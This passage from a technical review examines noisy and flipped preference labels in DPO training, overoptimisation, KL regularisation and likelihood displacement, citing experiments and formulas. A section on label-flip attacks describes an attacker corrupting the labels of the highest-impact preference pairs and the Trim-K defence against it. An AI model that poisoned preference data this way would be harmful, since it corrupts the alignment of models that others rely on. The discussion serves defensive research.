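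The filter also ignored whether each recorded label agreed with the gold model's preference. A threshold of 0.5 removed nothing, which means that the confidence measured only the size of the gap between the two responses. Comparing the gold model's preference with each label would have exposed every flip, including the random ones. An imperfect reward model can also help. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped at random and a reward model picks the truly better response 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the flips. Dropping the pairs where it disagrees with the label keeps 68% of the data and cuts the share of wrong labels from 20% to 6%. So filtering can work against random flips if it uses the sign of the margin, as the ensemble of ten reward models did on Anthropic's dialogues. It works less well when the reward model has learned the raters' own mistakes.

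The formula for DPO's best margin suggests that raising β failed because label noise already shrinks the learned preference, and a higher β shrinks it further. Suppose 90% of judges prefer one response, and 20% of all labels are then flipped at random. The recorded share preferring that response falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. At β = 0.1, the best margin is then 10.5, compared with 22 for clean labels. Doubling β to 0.2 reduces it to 5.2.

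Stronger regularisation toward the reference model could still help in another way, by stopping the model from memorising individual wrong labels. The experiment is a weak test of this because Gao and colleagues started from β = 0.5, five times the common default. It provides little evidence on whether a developer using 0.01 would benefit from moving to 0.1.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

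A developer who knows roughly how many labels are wrong can leave both the data and β alone and change the loss. Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(βm) for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair, ℓ(−m) for the loss with the label reversed, and ε for the flip rate. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, mixes the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conservative}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

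Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss and rescale:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The minus sign makes the correction exact on average. A pair with true margin m is labelled correctly with probability 1 − ε and in reverse with probability ε. Averaging the robust loss over both cases cancels the ℓ(−m) terms and leaves [(1−ε)² − ε²]ℓ(m)/(1−2ε), which equals ℓ(m), the loss on clean labels.

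The two formulas are easy to confuse. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, print the version with the plus sign under the name of robust DPO and describe it as label smoothing. In the example above, where 90% of judges agree and 20% of labels are flipped, the two losses move the model in opposite directions:

| Loss | Preference the model learns | Margin at β = 0.1 |
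|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary DPO | 90% | 22.0 |
| Noisy labels, ordinary DPO | 74% | 10.5 |
| Noisy labels, conservative DPO | 64% | 5.9 |
| Noisy labels, robust DPO | 90% | 22.0 |

Conservative DPO adds to the shrinkage caused by noisy labels, much as a higher β does. It is still useful because, when each pair has one judgement, it gives the margin a finite target (13.9 at these settings), which ordinary DPO does not.

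Robust DPO is riskier in that respect. It weights each pair by β[σ(−βm) + ε/(1−2ε)], which at ε = 0.2 never falls below a third of β, however large the margin m. With a single judgement per pair, the loss can fall without limit. The method also gives wrong labels more weight than ordinary DPO does, and relies on the more numerous correct labels to outweigh them.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that robust DPO needs about 1/(1−2ε)² times as much data as DPO with clean labels, where ε is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as much at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. The steep increase at high flip rates fits the accelerating losses that Gao and colleagues measured. The proof covers models that are linear in fixed features, and it assumes that the flip rate is known and that the examples cover those features well.

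In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews on 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. Ordinary DPO averaged 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. The two methods with finite target margins did worst, which is another sign that limiting the margin does not correct for wrong labels. But positive sentiment is an easy target, and the experiment probably used far more data than it needed.

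They also trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogues without flipping any more labels, assuming that 10% were already wrong. Robust DPO improved the win rate over the SFT model by 51%, DPO by 46% and conservative DPO by 39%. The methods ranked in the same order as before, though nobody knows the dataset's true flip rate.

A single flip rate for all pairs suits accidental labelling errors but not honest disagreement, which is concentrated in close pairs. At a temperature of 1, stochastic noise is exactly the disagreement that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so the ordinary DPO loss already accounts for it and the robust loss would overstate the raters' preferences.

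### A separate allowance for each pair

Soft labels replace the single flip rate with an estimate for each pair. If seven of ten raters prefer a response, its soft label p̂ is 0.7. The conservative formula can use p̂ in place of 1 − ε. It then no longer shrinks the preference twice, because p̂ represents the raters' votes and the model's best estimate is p̂.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) objects that matching p̂ is the wrong aim for near ties. It proposes scaling the margin instead:

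$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(2\hat p-1)\,m\big)$$

At the start of training, both losses give a near tie with p̂ = 0.55 a weight of 0.05β, a tenth of what ordinary DPO gives. If other pairs then teach the model to favour the chosen response, so that βm reaches 1, the conservative loss reduces the margin with a weight of 0.18β, because the model's preference probability is now higher than p̂. The geometric loss still increases the margin, with a weight of 0.05β. It gives a pair no weight at p̂ = 0.5, which makes it a soft form of selection.

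Which behaviour is better depends on what the model is for. The conservative loss reproduces the raters' division of opinion, which is the aim of the KL-regularised objective, but a developer usually wants the best answer. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, the conservative loss produced a policy that closely matched the training data, but its most likely action had a low reward. The geometric loss moved probability to high-reward actions. On the Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues, with soft labels from the language model PaLM 2-L, geometric averaging gave its largest gains where most labels indicated only moderate confidence.

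Neither version can reverse a wrong label. The estimate p̂ is at least 0.5 for the response marked as better, so a soft label can only reduce a doubtful pair's influence. If only one rater sees a pair and accidentally mislabels it, the error won't show in the estimate.

Sun and colleagues' method, γ-PO, instead gives each pair its own target margin γ, which it subtracts from the pair's margin inside σ and recalculates during training. Pairs that the model already separates widely get higher targets, and ambiguous pairs get lower ones. A KL penalty keeps the targets from spreading too far apart.

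Lowering a pair's target margin changes the weight of an ambiguous pair but has little effect on pairs that the model ranks strongly against their labels. In SimPO, lowering the target from 1 to 0.6 for a pair with a scaled margin of 0.2 cuts its weight from 0.69 to 0.60. For a pair with a margin of −3, lowering the target from 1 to 0.2 only cuts the weight from 0.98 to 0.96. The sigmoid σ, which sets the weight, is nearly flat there, so a clear-cut pair with a flipped label keeps almost all of its weight.

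Sun and colleagues also derive an approximate link between γ-PO and label smoothing with a rate that varies by pair. The approximation requires the change in target to be much smaller than the pair's margin, so it breaks down near a margin of zero, where the ambiguous pairs are. Adding γ-PO to SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Qwen 2.5 7B on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.1% to 39.0%, and the average improvement across benchmarks was 4.4%. These experiments used UltraFeedback prompts with pairs labelled by a reward model. The results show that γ-PO helps on such data, but they do not isolate its effect on wrong labels.

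### Flipped labels in safety training

In a controlled test in March 2026, Liu, Yang and colleagues (*CompassDPO*) trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on about 27,000 pairs labelled for safety, with 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the labels flipped at random.

Their own method makes two changes in each batch, both based on the implicit margin. After the first 30% of training, it mixes some of the reversed loss into the loss for pairs with strongly negative margins, with a cap on the total amount of mixing. It then lowers the highest losses in the batch part of the way towards the 70th percentile. This keeps the high-loss pairs in training but limits how far a few of them can dominate an update.

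The table gives win rates judged by GPT-4.1-mini and the share of answers that MD-Judge, a safety classifier, marked as unsafe. Dr. DPO is a DPO variant that guards against the worst plausible errors in the data. Results at 10% and 20% mostly fell between the columns shown.

| Method | Win rate (%), no flips | Win rate (%), 30% flipped | Unsafe (%), no flips | Unsafe (%), 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
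| DPO | 44.2 | 41.8 | 57.1 | 69.1 |
| Conservative DPO | 45.3 | 42.7 | 60.3 | 71.3 |
| Robust DPO | 46.5 | 43.0 | 57.8 | 65.7 |
| IPO | 45.3 | 42.2 | 61.7 | 68.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 52.9 | 17.0 | 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 55.1 | 13.0 | 22.1 |

CompassDPO performed best at every flip rate, but it had nearly all of its advantage before any labels were flipped. Its lead over DPO in win rate fell from 15.7 points with no flips to 13.3 points with 30% of labels flipped, so by this measure the noise hurt it slightly more than it hurt DPO. Its lead on unsafe answers grew only slightly, from 44 to 47 points.

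The original safety labels surely contain errors, and CompassDPO may be dealing with those. Alternatively, ordinary DPO may have been a weak baseline here, since training on clean data raised Pythia's win rate only four points from its 40.2% before any training. In tests of the two components, capping the high losses helped more than mixing in reversed labels. That result also fits either explanation, because a high loss can mean a wrong label or a hard pair.

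### When someone chooses which labels to flip

An attacker who wants to mislead a model will choose which labels to flip rather than flip them at random. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) presents a defence that removes the pairs that would do the most damage if flipped, whether or not anyone has flipped them.

The defence, Trim-K, relies on a property of models that are linear in fixed features. Reversing a pair's label changes its gradient by exactly βv, where v is the difference between the features of the two responses, whatever the current state of the model. The length of βv is the same for either label, so a developer can compute it before training and an attacker cannot change it by flipping labels. Trim-K drops the K pairs for which this length is greatest, where K is an upper limit on the number of flipped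 labels. A softer version keeps those pairs at reduced weight.

Trim-K will often remove many of the pairs that the confidence filter ranks highest, because two responses need different features to have a wide reward gap. Each method can suit its own kind of noise, since the expected damage from a pair is the chance of a wrong label times the harm that label would do. Assuming, as a rough guide, that the harm is proportional to the reward gap, the expected damage at gaps of 0.2, 1 and 3 is 0.09, 0.27 and 0.14 with stochastic noise at a temperature of 1. With 20% random flips, it is 0.04, 0.20 and 0.60. Clear-cut pairs are the least likely to be mislabelled when raters err on close calls, but they have the highest expected damage when errors can fall anywhere, and an attacker would target them.

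Yang and colleagues tested the method on 160,000 pairs from SHP, using a linear model on sentence embeddings, with an attacker flipping 30% of the labels. They measured each resulting policy's KL divergence from a policy trained on clean labels, so lower is better. When the attacker flipped the labels of the highest-impact pairs, DPO scored 0.155, Trim-K 0.018 and the softer version 0.064. This test favours Trim-K because it removes essentially the same pairs that the attacker corrupts.

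A second attack spread its flips more widely to steer the model towards a chosen target. Against this attack, Yang and colleagues added a quadratic penalty that pulls the parameters towards the reference model. DPO with the penalty scored 0.130, and adding Trim-K lowered this to 0.118. They report that the penalty helps against this attack but does harm against the other one, where trimming already handles the flips. Regularising toward a reference model can therefore limit the damage from wrong labels that selection misses. The penalty acts on parameters and differs from raising β. None of these models generated text. At attack budgets below 20%, the harm from discarding good data and from the penalty itself could exceed the benefit.

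### What a single label can reveal

In the same month, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, took the opposite course and tried to work out which labels are wrong. They give every pair a reliability w between 0 and 1 and model the chance of its recorded label as

$$w\,\sigma(\beta m) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

When a pair's weight w is 1, training on it is ordinary DPO. At w = ½ the pair has no effect, and at w = 0 the model trains on the reversed label. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model's ranking of the pair clearly contradicts the label. Training starts with an ordinary DPO run, so that the model has some basis for ranking pairs differently from their labels, and then alternates between updating the model and updating the pair weights.

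Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well any such method can detect flipped labels. If a pair's true reward gap is known and its label is as likely to be flipped as not, the best possible test for a flip, given one annotation, is still wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^gap). For gaps of 0.2, 1 and 3 that is 45%, 27% and 5%, the same as the stochastic flip rates above. On a close pair, a labelling mistake looks the same as an honest disagreement. Finding every flip in a dataset requires gaps that grow with the logarithm of the dataset's size, which means a gap of about 10 for 20,000 pairs.

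Their language-model test used Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, β = 0.01 and three random seeds. Conservative and robust DPO were both given the true flip rate. The test also included PLC-DPO, which corrects labels during training. The table gives each method's win rate against DPO trained on clean labels, as judged by a reward model. A win rate of 50% means no loss from the noise.

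| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability weighting | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The first three rows rank in the order the formulas predict. Conservative DPO shrinks an already weakened preference and did worse than no correction, while robust DPO recovered part of the loss. The last two methods did no worse as the noise increased. PLC-DPO was a point ahead of the other with no labels flipped, but with 10, 20 and 30% flipped, the two differed by no more than the variation between seeds.

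It is less clear that reliability weighting and PLC-DPO succeed by finding the wrong labels. Reliability weighting flagged 30 to 31% of the flipped pairs, along with 11 to 13% of the correct ones, and at best half of its flags were right. PLC-DPO corrected flipped pairs no more often than chance would predict, yet it did equally well. Both also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped. Detection was better in Luo and colleagues' simulations, where their method caught 95% of flips on clear-cut pairs and flagged under 1% of the rest, but a language model's margins are a much poorer guide to which labels are wrong. Perhaps both methods help mainly by reducing the influence of pairs that the model cannot fit, whether the labels are wrong or the pairs are just hard.

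### The comparison that is still missing

None of the later language-model tests repeats the comparison that Gao and colleagues made. They compare new losses with old ones at a given β, but not with filtering the pairs or regularising more strongly toward the reference model. Settling the question would take the same experiment on current models, with a filter that a developer could build in practice.

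The filter's reward model should learn from the corrupted labels, so that some of the raters' errors carry over into its margins. The experiment should mix random flips with errors on close pairs, since real datasets contain both and Gao and colleagues tested each kind alone. The filter should be tested with and without the sign of the margin, each at values of β from about 0.01 upwards. Training on a random subset of the same size would show how much of any gain comes from shorter training. The final judge should be independent of the filter's reward model.

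The most informative condition would be one where the reward model and the raters are wrong about the same pairs. A filter cannot remove those errors at any threshold, because the reward margins support the wrong labels. If stronger regularisation toward the reference model copes with label noise any better than selection does, the difference is most likely to appear in this condition.

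## Which approach prevents overoptimisation

The gold-reward experiment of 2022 showed that overoptimisation can occur even when every label is correct. A developer can respond by limiting how far the model moves from the reference model or by choosing different pairs. The evidence on limiting movement is more direct, but it supports the KL penalty less than the theory suggests.

### Plotting quality against distance

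Researchers save copies of the model during training to find the point where quality starts to fall. They estimate each copy's KL divergence from the reference model and measure its quality by gold reward or win rate. They usually plot quality against the square root of the KL divergence, because early gains are roughly proportional to it. When β is large, the best model's average reward exceeds the reference model's by about V/β, where V is the variance of the reward across the reference model's responses. Its KL divergence is about V/(2β²), so the gain is about √(2V × KL).

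In their reinforcement-learning runs, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold reward at a distance d = √KL followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants a and b change smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. The gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero when d is e times larger, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times that at the peak. For illustration, a = 1 and b = 0.4 give these gains:

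| KL divergence | 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.79 | 1.54 | 0 |

The first unit of KL divergence brings more than half of the maximum gain. The gain changes fairly little near its peak, so a model that reaches a divergence of 50 when the best value is 20 loses only about a seventh of the gain. Larger language models gained less from this training, but their gains peaked at about the same KL divergence as those of smaller models.

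*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that Gao and colleagues varied the size of the preference dataset but found no explicit law for its effect. Their formula therefore can't predict how far the peak would move if a developer discarded nine tenths of the pairs.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO's win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. IPO also overoptimised, as did SLiC, an older method whose loss reaches zero once the margin passes a set value. Both give the margin a finite target, so a finite target is not enough to prevent the decline. Rafailov and colleagues also tried penalising length, since over-long answers are a common symptom, but overoptimisation remained and the penalty may have made it worse.

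### Whether a KL penalty does more than stopping early

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty as a remedy for overoptimisation. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably raise the gold reward. This suggests that a model that settles at a divergence of 20 with a penalty is about as good as one trained without a penalty and stopped at 20. The penalty can keep a model from moving too far from the reference model, but a developer needs some measure of true quality to choose the penalty's strength, β, just as they would to choose a stopping point.

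Limiting how far a model moves during training can still matter a great deal. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) compares the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability over many responses. Up to a constant, an entropy bonus is a KL penalty whose reference model gives every possible response the same probability. The comparison therefore tests whether the model needs to stay close to a sensible reference model.

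The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on the Reddit summaries by reinforcement learning against a reward model. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, training with the KL penalty worked well, while every run with an entropy bonus overoptimised. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth stabilised training with the bonus for the smallest and largest models, but the smallest did about as well without it. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised at all six strengths of the bonus, even at a twentieth of the original learning rate.

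Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to what each term does when the model drifts from the reference model. The KL penalty grows and pulls the model back. The entropy bonus grows whenever the model's own responses become less probable, so it can reward further drift. They ran each setting only once, but the differences were large.

The 2.8-billion-parameter model also collapsed at KL divergences at which the other two did not. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' finding that the peak hardly depended on the language model's size, and suggests that the safe KL divergence may differ between models.

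### Why DPO's constraint weakens with distance

DPO does not compute a KL penalty during training. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, examine what takes its place. When the implicit margin m is near zero, the DPO loss for one pair is approximately

$$0.693 - \tfrac12\,\beta m + \tfrac18\,\beta^2 m^2$$

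The βm term increases the margin, and the squared term counteracts this. The preference pairs come from a fixed dataset. If they were sampled from the model during training, the squared term would on average pull the model towards the reference model, as a KL penalty does. With fixed pairs, as the model moves away from the reference model, the squared term increasingly lowers the probability of both recorded responses. That probability goes to responses outside the dataset, which the labels don't cover.

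Nguyen and colleagues compared the gradients of the squared term and the KL divergence in a toy problem with four possible responses. The two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction at high β but diverged at low β, where they could even point in opposite directions.

The approximation also fails at wide margins. At βm = 3 it gives a loss of 0.32 and would push the margin back down, whereas the true loss is 0.05 and keeps falling as the margin grows. With one judgement per pair, DPO's resistance to a growing margin therefore disappears when the model has moved furthest.

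Importance sampling is a standard way to correct for samples that come from the wrong distribution. Nguyen and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by a weight

$$w = \min\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)},\; \epsilon\right)$$

The weight is large when the current model is more likely than the reference model to write the two responses, and the cap ε stops a few pairs from dominating. The printed formula has "max" instead of "min", but the text describes a cap, so this must be a misprint.

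In the egg example, the log-ratios of +2 and −3 give a weight of e⁻¹, or 0.37. If both responses had become much less likely, with log-ratios of −10 and −15, the weight would be e⁻²⁵ and the pair would have almost no effect. Ordinary DPO treats the two cases alike because the margin is 5 in both.

To test the method, Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the Reddit summaries, with three random seeds. A larger reward model both labelled the pairs and judged the results, so label noise could not cause a decline. They compared three values of β:

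- At β = 0.01, ordinary DPO peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then got worse, as did versions with an added SFT loss or a length penalty. χ²-preference optimisation (χPO) did not overoptimise. With importance weights, quality kept rising or stayed level, and the model stopped moving at a KL divergence of about 30.
- At β = 0.1, where the constraint already limits drift, the importance-weighted model moved further from the reference model than the others did and reached a higher win rate.
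- Averaged over the runs at each β, including the intermediate value of 0.05, importance weighting had the highest win rate.

The benefit at β = 0.01 resembles early stopping. The average ratio between the two models' probabilities fell during training, so fewer and fewer pairs had any effect. The developer doesn't need a validation set to find the stopping point. Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that their method gets more quality from each unit of distance. That would go beyond what Gao and colleagues found for a KL penalty, but it needs confirmation on larger models.

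The method's advantage was smaller in ordinary use, with one pass through the data at β = 0.05. On Anthropic's dialogues, its win rate as judged by GPT-4 was 74.0%, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, its win rate was 6.3%, compared with 5.8% for DPO and 6.9% for χPO.

### SimPO and the learning rate

SimPO has no reference model in its loss, so any limit on how far training moves the model must come from elsewhere. Çağatan and Akgün used SimPO to train the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summaries, with target margins from 0 to 2. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO, the model overoptimised at every margin, and larger margins made it worse. The main sign they describe is an extreme fall in the probability of the responses, which is weaker evidence than a falling win rate. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO performed well, and a suitable margin helped.

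They conclude that reference models are "neither necessary nor sufficient" to prevent overoptimisation on a fixed dataset. DPO's decline at low β is good evidence that a reference model is not sufficient. The evidence that it is unnecessary is weaker, because a low learning rate may only delay the decline, and these were single runs of a small model.

Çağatan and Akgün's explanation is that the reference model has less effect in DPO than the theory suggests. During DPO training, the average difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses stayed within a narrow range, so subtracting it is much like subtracting SimPO's fixed margin. However, the average does not show how the difference varies between pairs, and they acknowledge that a fixed margin cannot adapt to harder and easier pairs.

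### Selecting pairs is also optimisation against a proxy

A developer who keeps only the pairs with the widest explicit margins is optimising against a reward model, even if the language model never receives a score from it. The more pairs the developer discards, the more the reward model's errors determine which remain. Systematic bias does more harm here than independent random error, as it does in overoptimisation generally.

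Suppose the true margins in a dataset are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to length, so the chosen response is longer in half the pairs. The reward model is biased toward long answers, and adds half a point to the margin when the chosen response is longer and subtracts half a point when it is shorter.

| Pairs kept | Share in which the chosen response is longer |
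|---|---|
| All | 50% |
| Widest 10% | 87% |
| Widest 1% | 95% |

In this example, the full dataset does not train the model to write longer answers, but the selected pairs do, even if all their labels are correct. Selection therefore creates the kind of error that leads to overoptimisation, and a low β would amplify the effect on length.

This argument is an inference, though two findings fit it. Reward models often disagree about which pairs have wide margins, and in the Sweet Spot study, training on the pairs with the widest margins produced worse models than training on pairs with moderately wide ones. Neither finding shows how quality changes with distance from the reference model.

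Selection also affects how far the model moves from the reference model. Strongly separated pairs rarely contradict each other, so training can keep increasing their margins. Selection alone did not prevent this for Deng and colleagues, who had to limit training on the pairs with the widest margins to avoid garbled text.

Training on a smaller dataset for the same number of passes means fewer updates, which has the same effect as stopping early. This effect does not explain the gains that Deng and colleagues found over random subsets of the same size, but a better result after short training does not show that the model could safely train for longer.

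### Falling probabilities for the chosen responses

Likelihood displacement, in which the chosen responses become less likely, is a related failure. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the displacement benign if the probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Preference training can make the preferred answer less likely, even with a single prompt and one-word answers. When Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

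The cause is how a language model represents words. Each word has a vector, and training on a pair shifts the model's output in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose "No" is chosen over "Never", and the vectors are (1, 0.2) for "No", (1, −0.8) for "Never" and (−1, 0.6) for "Yes", where the first number represents negation. Subtracting "Never" from "No" leaves (0, 1), so the negation they share cancels out. The inner product with this direction is 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", so "Yes" gains probability relative to "No".

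For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). Let $H_c$ be the sum of the model's internal representations over the tokens of the chosen response, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses as more similar. When models were trained on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from different parts of the ranking, the chosen responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring set. All the sets were the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference. Two simpler measures, including the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement.

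In the most worrying result, DPO training intended only to make models refuse unsafe prompts made them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had two instruct models each write two responses to every unsafe prompt, and marked refusals as preferable. In over 70% of pairs, both responses were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from 80.5% to 54.8%.

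Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the drop in refusal rates. Adding an SFT loss on all the pairs also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

This is a clear success for selecting data, but it is little evidence about selecting by preference strength. The two correct-looking egg recipes that differ only in "ten minutes" and "three minutes" have very similar representations, yet one is clearly better, so the similarity filter could drop a pair that a margin filter would keep. Two equally good poems on different subjects could have dissimilar representations, and then only the similarity filter would keep them. Pairs of refusals are both similar and close in quality, so a margin filter might have helped in the safety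 experiment too, but that would need a separate test.

### Changing the loss to prevent displacement

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the KL penalty. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises distance from the reference model only on the responses in the dataset. If z is a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, the penalty is proportional to z log z, which is lowest at z = 1/e, or about 0.37. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the best model under this objective gives every response in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability.

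χPO's penalty is lowest at z = 0.57, where z is a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. Pipano and colleagues' method, SquaredPO, uses a penalty of ½(log z)², which is lowest at z = 1. Its loss compares β(log z)/z for the chosen and rejected responses, whereas DPO compares β log z. If the chosen response falls to a tenth of its reference probability, its implied reward is −23β, compared with −2.3β in DPO, so the loss pushes its probability back up much more strongly.

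Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained on the Reddit summaries at β = 0.01. The table gives its win rates in per cent against the same model before training.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 34.7 |

SquaredPO avoided the decline but barely improved the model. A possible reason is that (log z)/z in its formula is highest at z = e, so the loss gives no incentive to make a chosen response more than about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model. DPO did at least as well after one pass, so stopping early would have worked too. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO, so a better result may be possible.

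SquaredPO reduced displacement without removing it. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, add a penalty for changing the combined probability of the two recorded responses. With $\bar\pi$ for a response's average probability per token (a geometric mean), the penalty is

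$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi(y_c\mid x)+\bar\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)^2$$

Suppose a model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the data rank B above A. If a penalty keeps the total for A and B at 0.7, the model can learn the preference by moving A to 0.2 and B to 0.5, leaving C at 0.3. Without the penalty, the probabilities of A and B can both fall while C's rises.

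Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback for one pass, adding the penalty to DPO (N-DPO) and to SimPO (N-SimPO). Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the average change in points on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | DPO | N-DPO | SimPO | N-SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 23.7 / −2.8 | 25.5 / −1.0 | 26.3 / −3.3 | 26.1 / −3.4 |
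| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.7 / −3.3 | 25.0 / +3.0 | 26.7 / +1.1 | 25.5 / +3.7 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 9.0 / −1.6 | 9.9 / +0.7 | 5.2 / −0.7 | 8.7 / −4.8 |

The penalty improved DPO on both measures for all three models. Im and colleagues describe the gain in win rate for Llama as over 20%, but the rise from 21.72 to 24.97 is 15%. The results for SimPO are mixed. N-SimPO also brings back a reference model, since the penalty uses that model's probabilities. These runs show less displacement and better models, but they made only one pass over the data, so they don't show whether quality would hold up in longer training.

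A few tokens cause much of the displacement. In Llama trained with DPO, the log-probability of most tokens changed by less than 2.5, but that of the worst-affected token in a response typically fell by about 10, making that token roughly 22,000 times less likely. This concentration may explain why answers often improve even as the probability of the chosen responses falls. It also makes displacement an unreliable sign of overoptimisation.

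Razin and colleagues' comparison between filtering and adding an SFT loss may overstate the filter's advantage. In Im and colleagues' tests, adding an SFT loss to DPO cut Llama's length-controlled win rate to 4.1%, so it was a weak remedy there. A fairer comparison would test the similarity filter against SquaredPO or N-DPO on the same safety data.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

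A decisive test would return to the gold-reward set-up and vary selection and β together. A large reward model would label every pair correctly, and the experimenters would train a smaller one on those labels to act as the filter. They would then run DPO on five datasets:

- all the pairs
- a random tenth
- the tenth with the widest margins under the small reward model
- the tenth with the widest margins under the gold model
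- the tenth with the lowest CHES scores

Each dataset would need runs at several values of β, from about 0.01 to 0.5, with the same number of updates and several random seeds. The experimenters would plot gold reward against √KL throughout training.

If selection only shortens training, the curves for the selected pairs will match the curve for the random tenth at equal numbers of updates. If it makes longer training safer, the curves for the selected pairs will peak later or fall more slowly. The gap between the curves for pairs selected by the small reward model and pairs selected by the gold model would measure the harm done by the filter's errors. Comparing curves across values of β would show whether a stronger constraint raises the peak or, as Gao and colleagues found for the KL penalty, only keeps the model from going past it.

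## Whether selection and regularisation can replace each other

Selection and regularisation both change how much each preference pair affects the trained model, and for a single pair either can replace the other. DPO converges to an implicit margin of logit(p)/β, where p is the share of judges who prefer the chosen response. Replacing a pair with p = 73% by one with p = 88% therefore doubles the margin, as halving β would. Across a whole dataset the two are less interchangeable, because β rescales the target margin of every pair, while selection also changes which prompts the model trains on.

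### The selection built into DPO

DPO weights each pair by βσ(−βm). The factor σ(−βm) gradually filters out pairs the model has already separated, and β sets how quickly this happens.

| Value of σ(−βm) at a margin of | 0 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.007 | under 0.001 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

At a margin of 20, a pair has lost three quarters of its starting weight at β = 0.1 but only a tenth at β = 0.01. Lowering β therefore keeps more pairs contributing to training, as well as loosening the constraint.

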